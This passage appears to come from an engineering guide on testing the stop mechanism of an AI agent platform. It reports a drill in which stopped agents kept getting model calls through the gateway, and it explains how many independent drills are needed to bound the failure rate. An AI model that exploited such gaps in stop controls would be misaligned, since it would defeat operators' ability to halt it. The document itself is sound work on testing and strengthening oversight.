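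| Output tokens after the mailbox stop | At most 15,000 | 41,000 | Fail |
| Recovery time | Within 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Pass |
| Ordinary agent calls answered during the flood | At least half | 1,800 of 2,700 | Pass |

The token threshold is based on the calls already running at the stop. The simulated model writes 50 tokens a second, so a 5-second call produces 250. With 60 agent slots, calls in progress can produce at most 60 × 250 = 15,000 more tokens. The measured total was 26,000 tokens higher than this, so at least 104 calls began after the stop. The tool gateway refused late emails, so none went out, but the model gateway was still accepting calls from stopped agents.

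To test at twice capacity, the engineers start a run every 28 seconds. The probes also run before the flood and during recovery, to provide the other measurements. If even one email goes out unchecked, the platform fails, whatever its other results. The reviewer should reject this version of the platform. After the repair, the engineers should repeat the whole drill, because an extra check at the model gateway might slow something else down.

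### How much a clean record proves

If a platform fails to stop a run 1% of the time, it still has a 0.99^300 ≈ 5% chance of passing 300 independent drills in a row. After n drills without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
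| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten drills without a failure can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the platform fails to stop one run in four. With 300 drills and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and a single failure raises it to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, since an operator who stops 50 runs a day would have a failure every other day on average.

The same formula gives the number of measurements needed to check a 99th percentile. If 300 independent stops all finish within 5 seconds, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops under those conditions will finish within that time. With 30 stops, the reviewer can infer little about the 99th percentile from the slowest reading.

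The 300 probe stops in the worked drill aren't independent, because they share one flood, one software version and one set of saved logins. A fault that appears only when a particular cache is empty could affect all of them or none. If engineers ran 300 drills in ten sessions, and every drill in a session passed or failed together, they would have only ten independent results and an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. They should restart the platform between drills and vary the time of the stop, the shape of the fan-out and the gateway that fails. At 40 minutes each, 300 drills take 200 hours, or 20 hours on ten copies of the platform.

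The drills also have to resemble real floods. *Sovereign Execution Broker* reports 1,000 injected cases for each type of failure, including outdated revocation data, and its control handled all of them correctly. By the formula, the failure rate for such cases is probably below 0.3%, but this bound doesn't apply to kinds of failure that the researchers didn't inject. A new software version, model provider or queue setting weakens the evidence from earlier drills, so engineers should repeat at least some of those drills after every such change.
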